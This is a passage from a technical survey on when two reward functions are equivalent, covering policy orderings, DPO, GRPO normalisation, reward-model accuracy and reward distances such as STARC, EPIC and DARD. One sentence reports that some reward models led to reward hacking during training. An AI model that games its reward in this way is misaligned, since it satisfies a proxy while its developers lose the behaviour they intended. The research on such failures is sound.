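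As noted earlier, the optimal policies always determine the policy ordering only when there is one state and two actions. A policy is then a single probability, and the expected return can only increase with it, decrease with it or stay constant. People still easily confuse having the same optimal policies with having the same policy ordering, partly because the best-known theorems about optimal policies concern additive changes that have to work for every reward. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that if adding $F$ preserves the optimal policies of every starting reward, it also preserves every policy ordering.

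The proof takes the zero reward as the starting point. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so every policy must also be optimal under $0 + F = F$. All policies therefore have the same value $C$ under $F$, and since the values of two added rewards add up,

$$J_{R+F}(\pi) = J_R(\pi) + C \quad \text{for every } R \text{ and } \pi.$$

If every policy is optimal under $F$ in every state, all advantages under $F$ are zero, so $F$ must consist of shaping and redistribution. Adding $F$ to a reward therefore also preserves the entropy-regularised policy at any temperature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly find that, for entropy-regularised agents in continuous spaces, an added term leaves behaviour unchanged exactly when its advantages under the optimal policy, computed without the entropy bonus, are zero.

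The change from $R_1$ to $R_3$ is also additive, since it subtracts 1 from the reward for $b$. It preserves the optimal policy of $R_1$ but not of every reward. Applied to $(2.5, 3, 0)$, it gives $(2.5, 2, 0)$, and the best action changes from $b$ to $a$. A designer who knows nothing about the underlying reward must rule out changes like this one, so a bonus that preserves the optimal policies for every reward also preserves the whole ordering of policies.

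### If the environment may change

Two rewards may be equivalent in one environment but not in another. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with slippery ground, where each move takes the agent straight ahead or diagonally to either side, with probability 1/3 each. Suppose one reward gives 3 for a step straight to the right, −3 for a step straight to the left and 0 for all others. A second reward gives −3 for a step straight to the right and 3 for each diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On slippery ground, trying to go right averages 1 under both rewards, trying to go left averages −1, and trying to go up or down averages 0, so every policy has the same expected return under both. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, going right is best under the first reward and going left is best under the second. Similarly, Abel and colleagues prove that even if some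 reward expresses a task in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in both.

Skalse has conjectured that if two reward functions have the same optimal policies under every transition function, they also have the same policy ordering under every transition function, except where the optimal policies don't depend on the transitions. A reader sketched a counterexample, which we can work out with $\gamma = 0.4$. In one state $s$, a good action has reward 100 and two bad actions have rewards 0 and 1. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1. A second reward function swaps the rewards of the two bad actions and is otherwise the same.

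Only the good action is optimal in $s$, whatever the transition probabilities. A policy that always took a bad action in $s$ would never receive the reward of 100, so its value from $s$ would be at most $1/(1 - 0.4) \approx 1.67$, while the good action is worth at least 100. Swapping the rewards for the two bad actions therefore changes no optimal value, and the two reward functions have the same optimal actions in every state. The exception doesn't apply, because in other states the best action depends on which one leads to $s$. But if all three actions in $s$ lead to the same next state, the two reward functions rank the bad actions differently and so order policies differently. The same argument works for any discount below 0.99. A repaired conjecture would at least have to ignore actions that are not optimal under any transition function.

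## What the notions mean for language-model reward models

Developers of language models seldom have an exact formula for a good answer, so they often use a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. They usually train it on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. They use the scores to pick among responses, to train the language model further, or to judge which of two language models is better. These uses require different kinds of agreement between the learned reward and the true one.

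### A response as a single action

We can treat the prompt $x$ as the starting state and the whole response $y$ as one action, after which the episode ends. The language model is then the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the transitions are deterministic. If the reward depends only on the finished response, the two descriptions are equivalent.

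In this one-step problem, successor redistribution changes nothing that matters, and potential shaping adds the same number, $-\Phi(x)$, to the reward of every response to $x$. The conditions for agreement become simple:

| Two rewards agree about | Condition |
|---|---|
| The best responses to each prompt | The same responses score highest |
| The ranking of responses to each prompt | $r' = h_x(r)$, with an increasing function $h_x$ for each prompt |
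| The ranking of all prompt-response pairs | $r' = h(r)$, with one increasing function $h$ |
| The policy ordering | $r' = c\,r + f(x)$, with one constant $c > 0$ |
| The entropy-regularised policy, fixed $\beta$ | $r' = r + f(x)$ |
| Lotteries over prompt-response pairs | $r' = c\,r + k$, with constants $c > 0$ and $k$ |

The notion in the second row is new. Two reward models satisfy it if they agree about the policy ordering or about the ranking of all pairs. Satisfying it guarantees only that they agree about the best responses.

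### The prompt-only shift

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two rewards equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same human choices and lead to the same trained model.

The first claim uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for noisy comparisons with an inverse temperature of 1, applied to two responses to the same prompt. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so $f(x)$ cancels. They also determine that difference, so two reward functions that give the same probabilities for every pair of responses differ only by some $f(x)$.

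The second claim concerns KL-regularised tuning, the standard way to train a language model with a reward model. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training, and penalises departures from it. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. For each prompt, the objective is

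$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

(Rafailov and colleagues write $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, which is $1/\beta$ in the notation used here.) Define a new policy by reweighting the reference:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

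Substituting $r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi_r(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x)$ into the objective turns it into

$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the unique optimum. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the numerator of $\pi_r$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{\beta f(x)}$, so the factor cancels and $\pi_r$ is unchanged. This is the one-step case of the general softmax theorem, with a reference policy in place of uniform randomness. As in that theorem, the converse also holds, provided $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives every response positive probability.

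Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the cancellation. If we put the substitution formula into the Bradley-Terry model, $Z(x)$ drops out, and the probability of each human choice depends only on $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A developer can therefore fit the language model directly to the choices without training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each equivalence class contains exactly one reward of the form $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so DPO doesn't exclude any class.

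Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore provide exactly the reward information required for KL-regularised tuning, if people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If the formula's temperature is unknown, changing the weight of the KL penalty can compensate.

### Picking a response and tuning a model

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model generates $n$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This choice depends only on how the scores rank the responses to that prompt. Applying any increasing function to the scores, even a different one for each prompt, therefore doesn't change which response is kept.

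*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning that it puts prompt-response pairs in the right order, and that an increasing transformation of the reward "won't affect optimization results". An ordinary classifier can then replace the Bradley-Terry model. It learns to predict whether a response won its comparison, without seeing the other response. In more than 12,000 runs with six base models, classifiers generally picked better responses than Bradley-Terry models, although the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

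Sun and colleagues tested all these reward models by best-of-500 sampling, partly because training a language model for each run would have cost too much. Their results support the claim that order consistency is enough for picking responses, but it is not enough for KL-regularised tuning. Suppose the reference policy produces a good response 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, with $\beta = 1$. The tuned model produces the good response 23% of the time if it scores 1 point more than the bad one, and 86% of the time if it scores 4 points more. The ranking is the same in both cases, so best-of-4 sampling returns the good response 34% of the time in each.

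A correct ranking still gives a weaker guarantee. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if a reward ranks responses as the true reward does, the optimal policy under KL-regularised tuning improves on the reference policy. Tuning multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises with its score, so probability shifts towards responses that are better under the true reward, by an amount that depends on the gaps between scores.

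An increasing transformation can greatly change those gaps. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) stress-tests tuning with an extreme transformation that raises the absolute value of each reward to the eighth power and keeps its sign. Rewards of 1 and 2 become 1 and 256, so the gap between them grows from 1 to 255.

Developers can also choose a transformation on purpose. Suppose users will see the best of $k$ responses, so a model should be judged by its best attempt and not its average one. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that ordinary KL-regularised tuning achieves this if we replace each reward $r$ with

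$$S_x(r) = k \int_{-\infty}^{r} F_x(u)^{k-1}\, du,$$

where $F_x(u)$ is the probability that the optimal policy's response to $x$ scores at most $u$. $S_x$ never reverses the order of two responses. But on a hard prompt, where most responses score low, $F_x$ is larger and the same raw reward counts for more. *InfAlign* (2024) proves more generally that for any procedure applied to a model's outputs after training, some transformed reward makes ordinary tuning optimal for it.

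### Comparing models across prompts

To compare two language models by average reward, we also need the same unit of reward on every prompt. Suppose a test has two equally weighted prompts, and models $A$ and $B$ earn these average rewards:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Average with prompt 2 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model $A$ | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Model $B$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

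Doubling every reward on the second prompt doesn't change the ranking of responses to either prompt, but it makes $B$ the better model. The condition for the policy ordering therefore uses the same constant $c$ for all prompts. A shift that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which model is better. For example, adding 10 to every reward on the second prompt raises both models' averages by 5.

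Adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt matters more when the scores are used to select training data. If a developer scores responses to many prompts and keeps the best 30% overall, the constant can bring all of that prompt's responses into the selection. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the effect on 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left all rankings within prompts unchanged but replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses, depending on the reward model. The average rating of the selection fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.83, and the unadjusted scores gave 3.20 to 3.33.

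The Bradley-Terry model leaves each prompt's offset free, so the useful information in the unadjusted scores must have come from elsewhere, such as how a network generalises between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained reward models to match the average human rating on each prompt. At the larger of two sizes, these models selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by models trained only on differences within prompts, although those models ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%). The benefit depends on how much of the variation in ratings is between prompts, which was about a quarter in the set with 378 prompts.

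Another way to fix the offsets is to ask people to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons improved reward models substantially, mainly when responses to the same prompt were too similar to tell apart. But their annotator was a reward model, so it scored every response on one scale. As *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out, the method assumes that people also judge by a single scalar reward comparable between prompts. People may not be able to say whether a decent poem is a better response than a correct proof.

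### Dividing by the spread

The same issue arises in group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then gives response $i$ the estimated advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

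and makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean cancels any prompt-only shift. Dividing by the standard deviation, or spread, rescales the reward by a different factor on each prompt, and the table of models $A$ and $B$ shows that this can change which policy is better.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the scores in the table are success rates. If the model in training solves a prompt with probability $p$, the spread in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If it solves the first prompt half the time and the second 6.7% of the time, the spreads are 0.5 and 0.25, so the division multiplies rewards by 2 on the first prompt and by 4 on the second. With those weights, $B$ averages 1.9 and $A$ 1.7. If the model's success rates were swapped, the weights would be 4 and 2, and $A$ would average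 2.2 and $B$ 1.7. Each answer earns the same reward in both cases, but the weights depend on the current policy and keep changing as it learns.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what the changing weights add up to. For 0/1 rewards and large groups,

$$\frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

so GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts and not the average of $p$. Success rates of 0.75 and 0.66 have a higher average than 0.99 and 0.40, but the arcsine objective prefers the second pair (2.16 against 2.00). Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, so they agree about the ideal policy but not about how to rank imperfect ones. No fixed reward could reproduce the arcsine ranking, because policy value is linear in a policy's response probabilities and this objective is not.

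Liu and colleagues object that dividing by the spread creates a difficulty bias. A prompt that the model solves 5% or 95% of the time gets more than twice the weight of one it solves half the time, for no reason connected to the task. They note that normalising over a whole batch of prompts, which is common in reinforcement learning, avoids this. It divides all rewards by the same number, which is positive scaling. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, drops both the division by spread and a division by response length. It produced shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy, but because it removes both divisions at once, this is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the spread alone.

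If outcomes are random, the division can even reverse the ranking of responses to a single prompt. Suppose a model predicts the probability of an event that happens 80% of the time, and its reward is minus the squared error. Half the group predicts 0.8 and the other half predicts 1. The better prediction is 0.8, with an average reward of −0.16 compared with −0.20 for 1. The prediction of 1 scores 0.04 higher when the event happens and 0.36 lower when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread makes both gaps the same size, so the prediction of 1 gets an advantage of +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest. Training then favours overconfidence, a failure that *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports for GRPO.

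The main argument for dividing by the spread is that it helps optimisation. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) show that the spread tracks the local curvature of the objective, so the division works like an adaptive step size, with larger steps where the objective is flatter. They prove that, under mild conditions, training converges faster with the division than without it. The division also removes arbitrary differences in scale between prompts. This helps with a learned reward model whose scale may vary between them, but it is harder to justify for 0/1 rewards, where a reward of 1 already means a correct answer on every prompt.

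The choice of normalisation has often made little difference in practice. Ge and Liang found no statistically significant difference between the schemes at 7 billion parameters. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on school mathematics reached 52.6% accuracy with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's average lead of about 1 point is smaller than the 1.5-point gap between its two runs. The effect is clearer when the reward for one response depends on the others in its group. For a bonus that encourages varied answers, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that the division used in normalisation moves the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models settled within 0.01 of the predicted values.

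### Same ranking, different training

The standard test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. A perfect score shows only agreement about the ranking of responses to each prompt. We should therefore expect accuracy to predict success at best-of-$n$ sampling better than success at training, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) supports this. Its accuracy scores strongly predicted best-of-$n$ results, but training results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family.

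In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an existing reward model as the true reward and built a copy that ranked all responses identically but gave them scores that were closer together. They also trained five imperfect reward models. After putting all the models' rewards on a common scale, they used each model to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

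| Reward model | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Five imperfect models | 0.587 to 0.660 | 0.314 to 0.630 |
| True reward | 1.000 | 0.256 |
| Compressed copy of true reward | 1.000 | 0.111 |

The compressed copy raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on an imperfect model raised it faster than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance, −0.28 with accuracy and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one built to have low variance, so their exact values mean little.

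The cause is easy to see in the gradient that training follows. For one prompt, leaving out the KL penalty,

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - J)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big], \qquad \|\nabla J\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\|\nabla \log \pi(y)\|^2}.$$

If the responses the language model writes all get about the same score, the gradient is small, however well the reward ranks them. How much the scores vary depends on the policy as well as the reward, and Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models differed from one language model to another. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell when the reward model was imperfect.

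*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason why the gaps matter. In a simple softmax model, the update to each response is its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.3, and the rest have reward −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the updates are $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.0144$ for the best response and $0.3 \times 1.24 = 0.372$ for the mediocre one. Training therefore concentrates on the mediocre response first, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay there arbitrarily long. Lowering the mediocre response's reward to −1 makes the reward less accurate but lets training reach the best response sooner.

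The same effect appeared in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. The two rewards have the same optimal policies but order other policies differently. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one under the partial-credit reward, but could learn both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well.

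Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4 and in some settings negative. They also tried a modified accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse responses still score below the language model's average, since training won't make them more likely. This measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlations were still below 0.4.

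Reward models that give similar results in best-of-$n$ sampling can also give different results in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model gave similar best-of-$n$ results, but two of them soon led to reward hacking when used for training. Unlike the compressed copy, these models may have ranked some responses differently. Training can also reach responses that the original language model almost never wrote, and the reward models' rankings may have differed most on those.

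If the gaps between a learned reward model's scores are unreliable, training can use only the ranking. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values, from 2 for the best response in the group to −2 for the worst, so any two reward models that rank responses in the same order give identical training. With the same reward model and 8 responses per prompt, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way took 100 steps to match the validation reward that GRPO reached by the end of its run. An AI judge preferred its responses at that point to those of the final GRPO model 52% of the time. Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters showed similar speed-ups.

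However, the evenly spaced advantages are also larger. According to Choi and colleagues' formula, they increase the random part of the squared gradient by a factor of $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$, about 1.7 for groups of $G = 8$. Some of the extra speed may therefore come from bigger steps rather than from ignoring misleading gaps.

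## When two rewards agree only approximately

A learned reward almost never matches the true one exactly, so it usually fails exact tests of equivalence, and these tests don't distinguish small errors from large ones. In the three-action task, the rewards (1, 0.99, 0) and (0.99, 1, 0) share no optimal policy, but a planner that uses the second when the first is true loses only 0.01. $R_1$ and $R_2$ share all their optimal policies but disagree widely about other policies. Under $R_2$, always picking $c$ is as good as picking $a$ two thirds of the time and $b$ otherwise, while under $R_1$ the first policy is worth 0 and the second 2.67.

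A numerical distance could tell such cases apart, but treating rewards as vectors and measuring the length of their difference doesn't work. By this measure, $R_1$ and $R_4$ are 5.1 apart even though they rank all policies alike, while $0.01R_1$ and $-0.01R_1$, which rank all policies in opposite orders, are only 0.07 apart.

### Standardise, then measure

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove the irrelevant differences first. Their Standardised Reward Comparison takes three steps:

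1. Replace $R$ with a standard representative $c(R)$ of all the rewards that differ from it by potential shaping and successor redistribution. The function $c$ must be linear, and it must give two rewards the same representative only if they differ by these changes.
2. Divide $c(R)$ by its size, $n(c(R))$, to remove positive scaling. If the size is zero, leave it alone.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

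There are many ways to choose the representative. One is to fix any policy $\pi$, good or bad, and take

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s).$$

This is the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$, which neither shaping nor redistribution affects. Skalse and colleagues call the method value-adjusted levelling (VAL). Another choice is the representative with the smallest Euclidean length.

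In the three-action task, the second method subtracts the mean from the three rewards, and so does VAL if $\pi$ picks each action equally often. Dividing by Euclidean length and measuring Euclidean distance then gives:

| Reward | After subtracting the mean | Length | Distance from $R_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ = (3, 2, 0) | (1.33, 0.33, −1.67) | 2.16 | 0 |
| $R_4$ = (7, 5, 1) | (2.67, 0.67, −3.33) | 4.32 | 0 |
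| $R_5$ = (8, 7, 5) | (1.33, 0.33, −1.67) | 2.16 | 0 |
| $R_3$ = (3, 1, 0) | (1.67, −0.33, −1.33) | 2.16 | 0.38 |
| $R_2$ = (3, 0, 2) | (1.33, −1.67, 0.33) | 2.16 | 1.31 |
| $-R_1$ = (−3, −2, 0) | (−1.33, −0.33, 1.67) | 2.16 | 2 |

The largest possible distance is 2, for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. Some authors halve the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, which puts $R_3$ at 0.19 and $R_2$ at 0.65. The distance is zero exactly when the policy orderings match, because the steps remove exactly the three changes that preserve the ordering.

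The near-tied rewards (1, 0.99, 0) and (0.99, 1, 0) are only 0.017 apart. If we delete $c$ from the task, they become (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), which are at the maximum distance of 2. A planner that optimises the wrong reward still loses only 0.01, but that is now the entire difference between the best and worst policies. The distance changes because it measures disagreement relative to how much the policies differ in value.

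### Bounds on regret

Suppose someone starts with policy $\pi_1$ and switches to $\pi_2$ because a learned reward $R'$ ranks it at least as high, so $J'(\pi_2) \ge J'(\pi_1)$. The regret is $J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2)$, the value lost under the true reward $R$. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a constant $U$ such that, for all rewards and all such pairs of policies,

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R, R').$$

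They also prove a lower bound. There is a constant $L > 0$ such that, for any two rewards, some such pair of policies has a regret of at least

$$L \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R, R').$$

So a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and a large distance guarantees that some switch is costly.

To derive the upper bound, suppose the two standardised rewards differ by at most $\delta$ on every transition. Then each policy's values under the two rewards differ by at most $D = \delta/(1-\gamma)$. If the second reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then $\pi_2$ can be worse than $\pi_1$ under the first by at most $2D$, an error of $D$ for each policy. Undoing the standardisation multiplies this bound by the size of $c(R)$, which is at most a constant times the gap between the best and worst policies.

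The lower bound relies on the fact that the set of occupancy measures contains a small ball within the affine space they span. If the directions in which $J$ and $J'$ increase are at an angle of up to 90°, two policies with occupancy measures on opposite sides of the ball can tie under $J'$ while their values under $J$ differ in proportion to the sine of the angle. The disagreement is worse when the angle is larger than 90°, because moving in the direction that decreases $J$ fastest then increases $J'$.

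For $R_1$ and $R_3$, the worst switch is from always picking $b$ to picking $a$ one third of the time and $c$ otherwise. The two policies tie under $R_3$, but under $R_1$ the value falls from 2 to 1, so the regret is 1, or a third of the full range of 3. For $R_1$ and $R_2$, the worst switch is the one at the start of this section, and its regret is 2.67, or 89% of the range. The regrets are in the same order as the distances but not exactly proportional to them.

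Both bounds assume finitely many states and actions, and the same environment and discount. The constants depend on the environment and on the norms chosen, so a distance of 0.1 can give different regret bounds in different tasks. The bounds also cover every switch that $R'$ permits, including switches between bad policies. An exact planner has no regret if it uses $R_2$ in place of $R_1$, but the distance between the two rewards is still 1.31. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive measures.

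Any other distance with both bounds must stay within constant factors of this one, because the bounds relate both distances to the same worst-case regret. One distance can therefore go to zero only if the other does. For example, if we use VAL with the policy that always picks $c$, the distances from $R_1$ become 0.27 for $R_3$ and 1.50 for $R_2$.

### Low average error is not enough

Developers usually check a learned reward on held-out data. Skalse and colleagues object that this shows only that the reward is accurate on those data, while optimisation can lead the agent to behave in ways that the data rarely include.

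Suppose $R_1$ is the true reward, and the data contain $a$ 60% of the time, $b$ 39.9% and $c$ 0.1%. A learned reward of (3, 2, 10) for $a$, $b$ and $c$ has an average absolute error of only 0.01, but a planner that uses it always picks $c$ and loses all 3 points. The learned reward's distance from $R_1$ is 1.95, almost the maximum.

For $c$ to overtake $a$, the errors on those two actions must add up to at least 3, so an average error below 0.003 would rule out this mistake. If $c$ were a thousand times rarer in the data, the threshold would be a thousand times lower. A low average error can give a guarantee only if it is small compared with the probability of the rarest action that a planner might choose.

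### The earlier measures, EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first distance of this type in 2020, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It standardises a reward by

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent draws from fixed distributions that cover all states and actions. If we add a shaping term to $R$, its effects on the four parts cancel. EPIC then takes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards, which removes scaling.

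Shaping and scaling do not change the EPIC distance, but successor redistribution can, and the formula does not use the transition probabilities. This omission matters in the coin-flip task. Suppose that under both of two rewards, $b$ gives 1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails and $c$ gives 0, while $a$ gives 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. The coin is fair, so $b$ averages 0, and the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. But the EPIC distance is close to zero, because the large values they share dominate the correlation. Suppose instead that $a$ gives 1 under both rewards and the second reward swaps the values for heads and tails. Every policy then has the same value under both rewards, but the EPIC distance is close to its maximum of 1.

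EPIC has an upper bound on regret, but the bound is relative to the size of the whole reward function, not the gap between the best and worst policies. In the first coin example the reward's size is over 1,000 and the gap is 1, so the bound is of little use. EPIC has no lower bound on regret. Its upper bound, however, holds for every set of transition probabilities, which is useful if nobody knows where the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues reply that we can compute their own distance with the transition probabilities of whichever environment matters.

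EPIC also looks more reasonable as a measure of whether two rewards rank all lotteries over trajectories alike. If there is one starting state and every transition is possible, shaping and scaling are exactly the changes that preserve this ranking, so the EPIC distance is zero exactly when the two rankings are the same.

In 2022 Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which replaces the independent draws with successors that the environment could actually produce:

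$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

with $S' \sim \tau(s,A)$ and $S'' \sim \tau(s',A)$. This reduces the influence of impossible transitions but doesn't remove it, because the last term involves moves from a successor of $s$ to a successor of $s'$, which may be impossible. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states in a fixed cycle, where two rewards are zero on every possible transition and still have a positive DARD distance. DARD also leaves successor redistribution in place, and Wulfe and colleagues derived no regret bound for it.

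### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. For each pair they found the optimal policy for each reward, scored it under the other reward, and averaged the two losses as fractions of the possible range. With Euclidean norms throughout, the correlations with this regret were:

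| Measure | Changes it ignores | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, scaling | 0.778 |
| DARD | Shaping, scaling | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL | Shaping, redistribution, scaling | 0.856 |

The choice of norm also mattered. DARD reached a correlation of 0.861 with its best pair of norms, slightly above VAL with Euclidean norms, though VAL reached 0.873 with a different norm. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that gives unlikely transitions little weight and does not remove redistribution. The stronger argument for removing redistribution is that it made the results less sensitive to the norm. Among the versions that normalise, correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 for VAL and from 0.052 to 0.830 for EPIC.

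Normalisation contributed more than the choice of representative. With Euclidean norms, normalising without removing shaping or redistribution gave a correlation of 0.618, while VAL without normalisation gave 0.146. This is partly because the test rescaled 70% of the random rewards by a random factor. The test also covers only optimal policies, whereas the theorems cover switches between any two policies.

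In large environments we have to estimate these distances from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target, measuring each reward's distance from the original. The original reward with random shaping added, whose true distance is 0, came out at 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negated reward 1.71. The order is right, but sampling noise inflates the numbers because errors in either direction add to the distance. Estimates like these can rank candidate rewards but could not confirm that one of them is very close to the original.

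*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) examines another problem, data sets that contain only a small share of all transitions. In one test, EPIC was used to standardise a single transition in a task with eight states. Every reward was a randomly shaped version of the same constant, so EPIC should always give the same value. It did when all transitions were sampled, but the standard deviation of its results rose to 2.84 with about a third of transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. The paper's alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds terms that cancel shaping using mostly transitions that the data are likely to contain. Like EPIC, it ignores shaping and scaling, and it has an upper bound on regret.

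Nyanhongo and colleagues object to VAL because it requires a value function, which can take about as much computation as solving the task. Skalse and colleagues think their measures take little computation. VAL only has to evaluate one fixed policy, which can simply choose actions at random, but in a large environment that still requires training a network.

### Slightly wrong models of behaviour

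A distance between rewards also lets us measure how much harm a slightly wrong model of a demonstrator does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the halved distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. For the two softmax models, they show that the learned reward is guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one if and only if the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. A wrong temperature still does no harm, but an error in the discount or the transition probabilities, however small, removes any guarantee that the distance is below 0.5.

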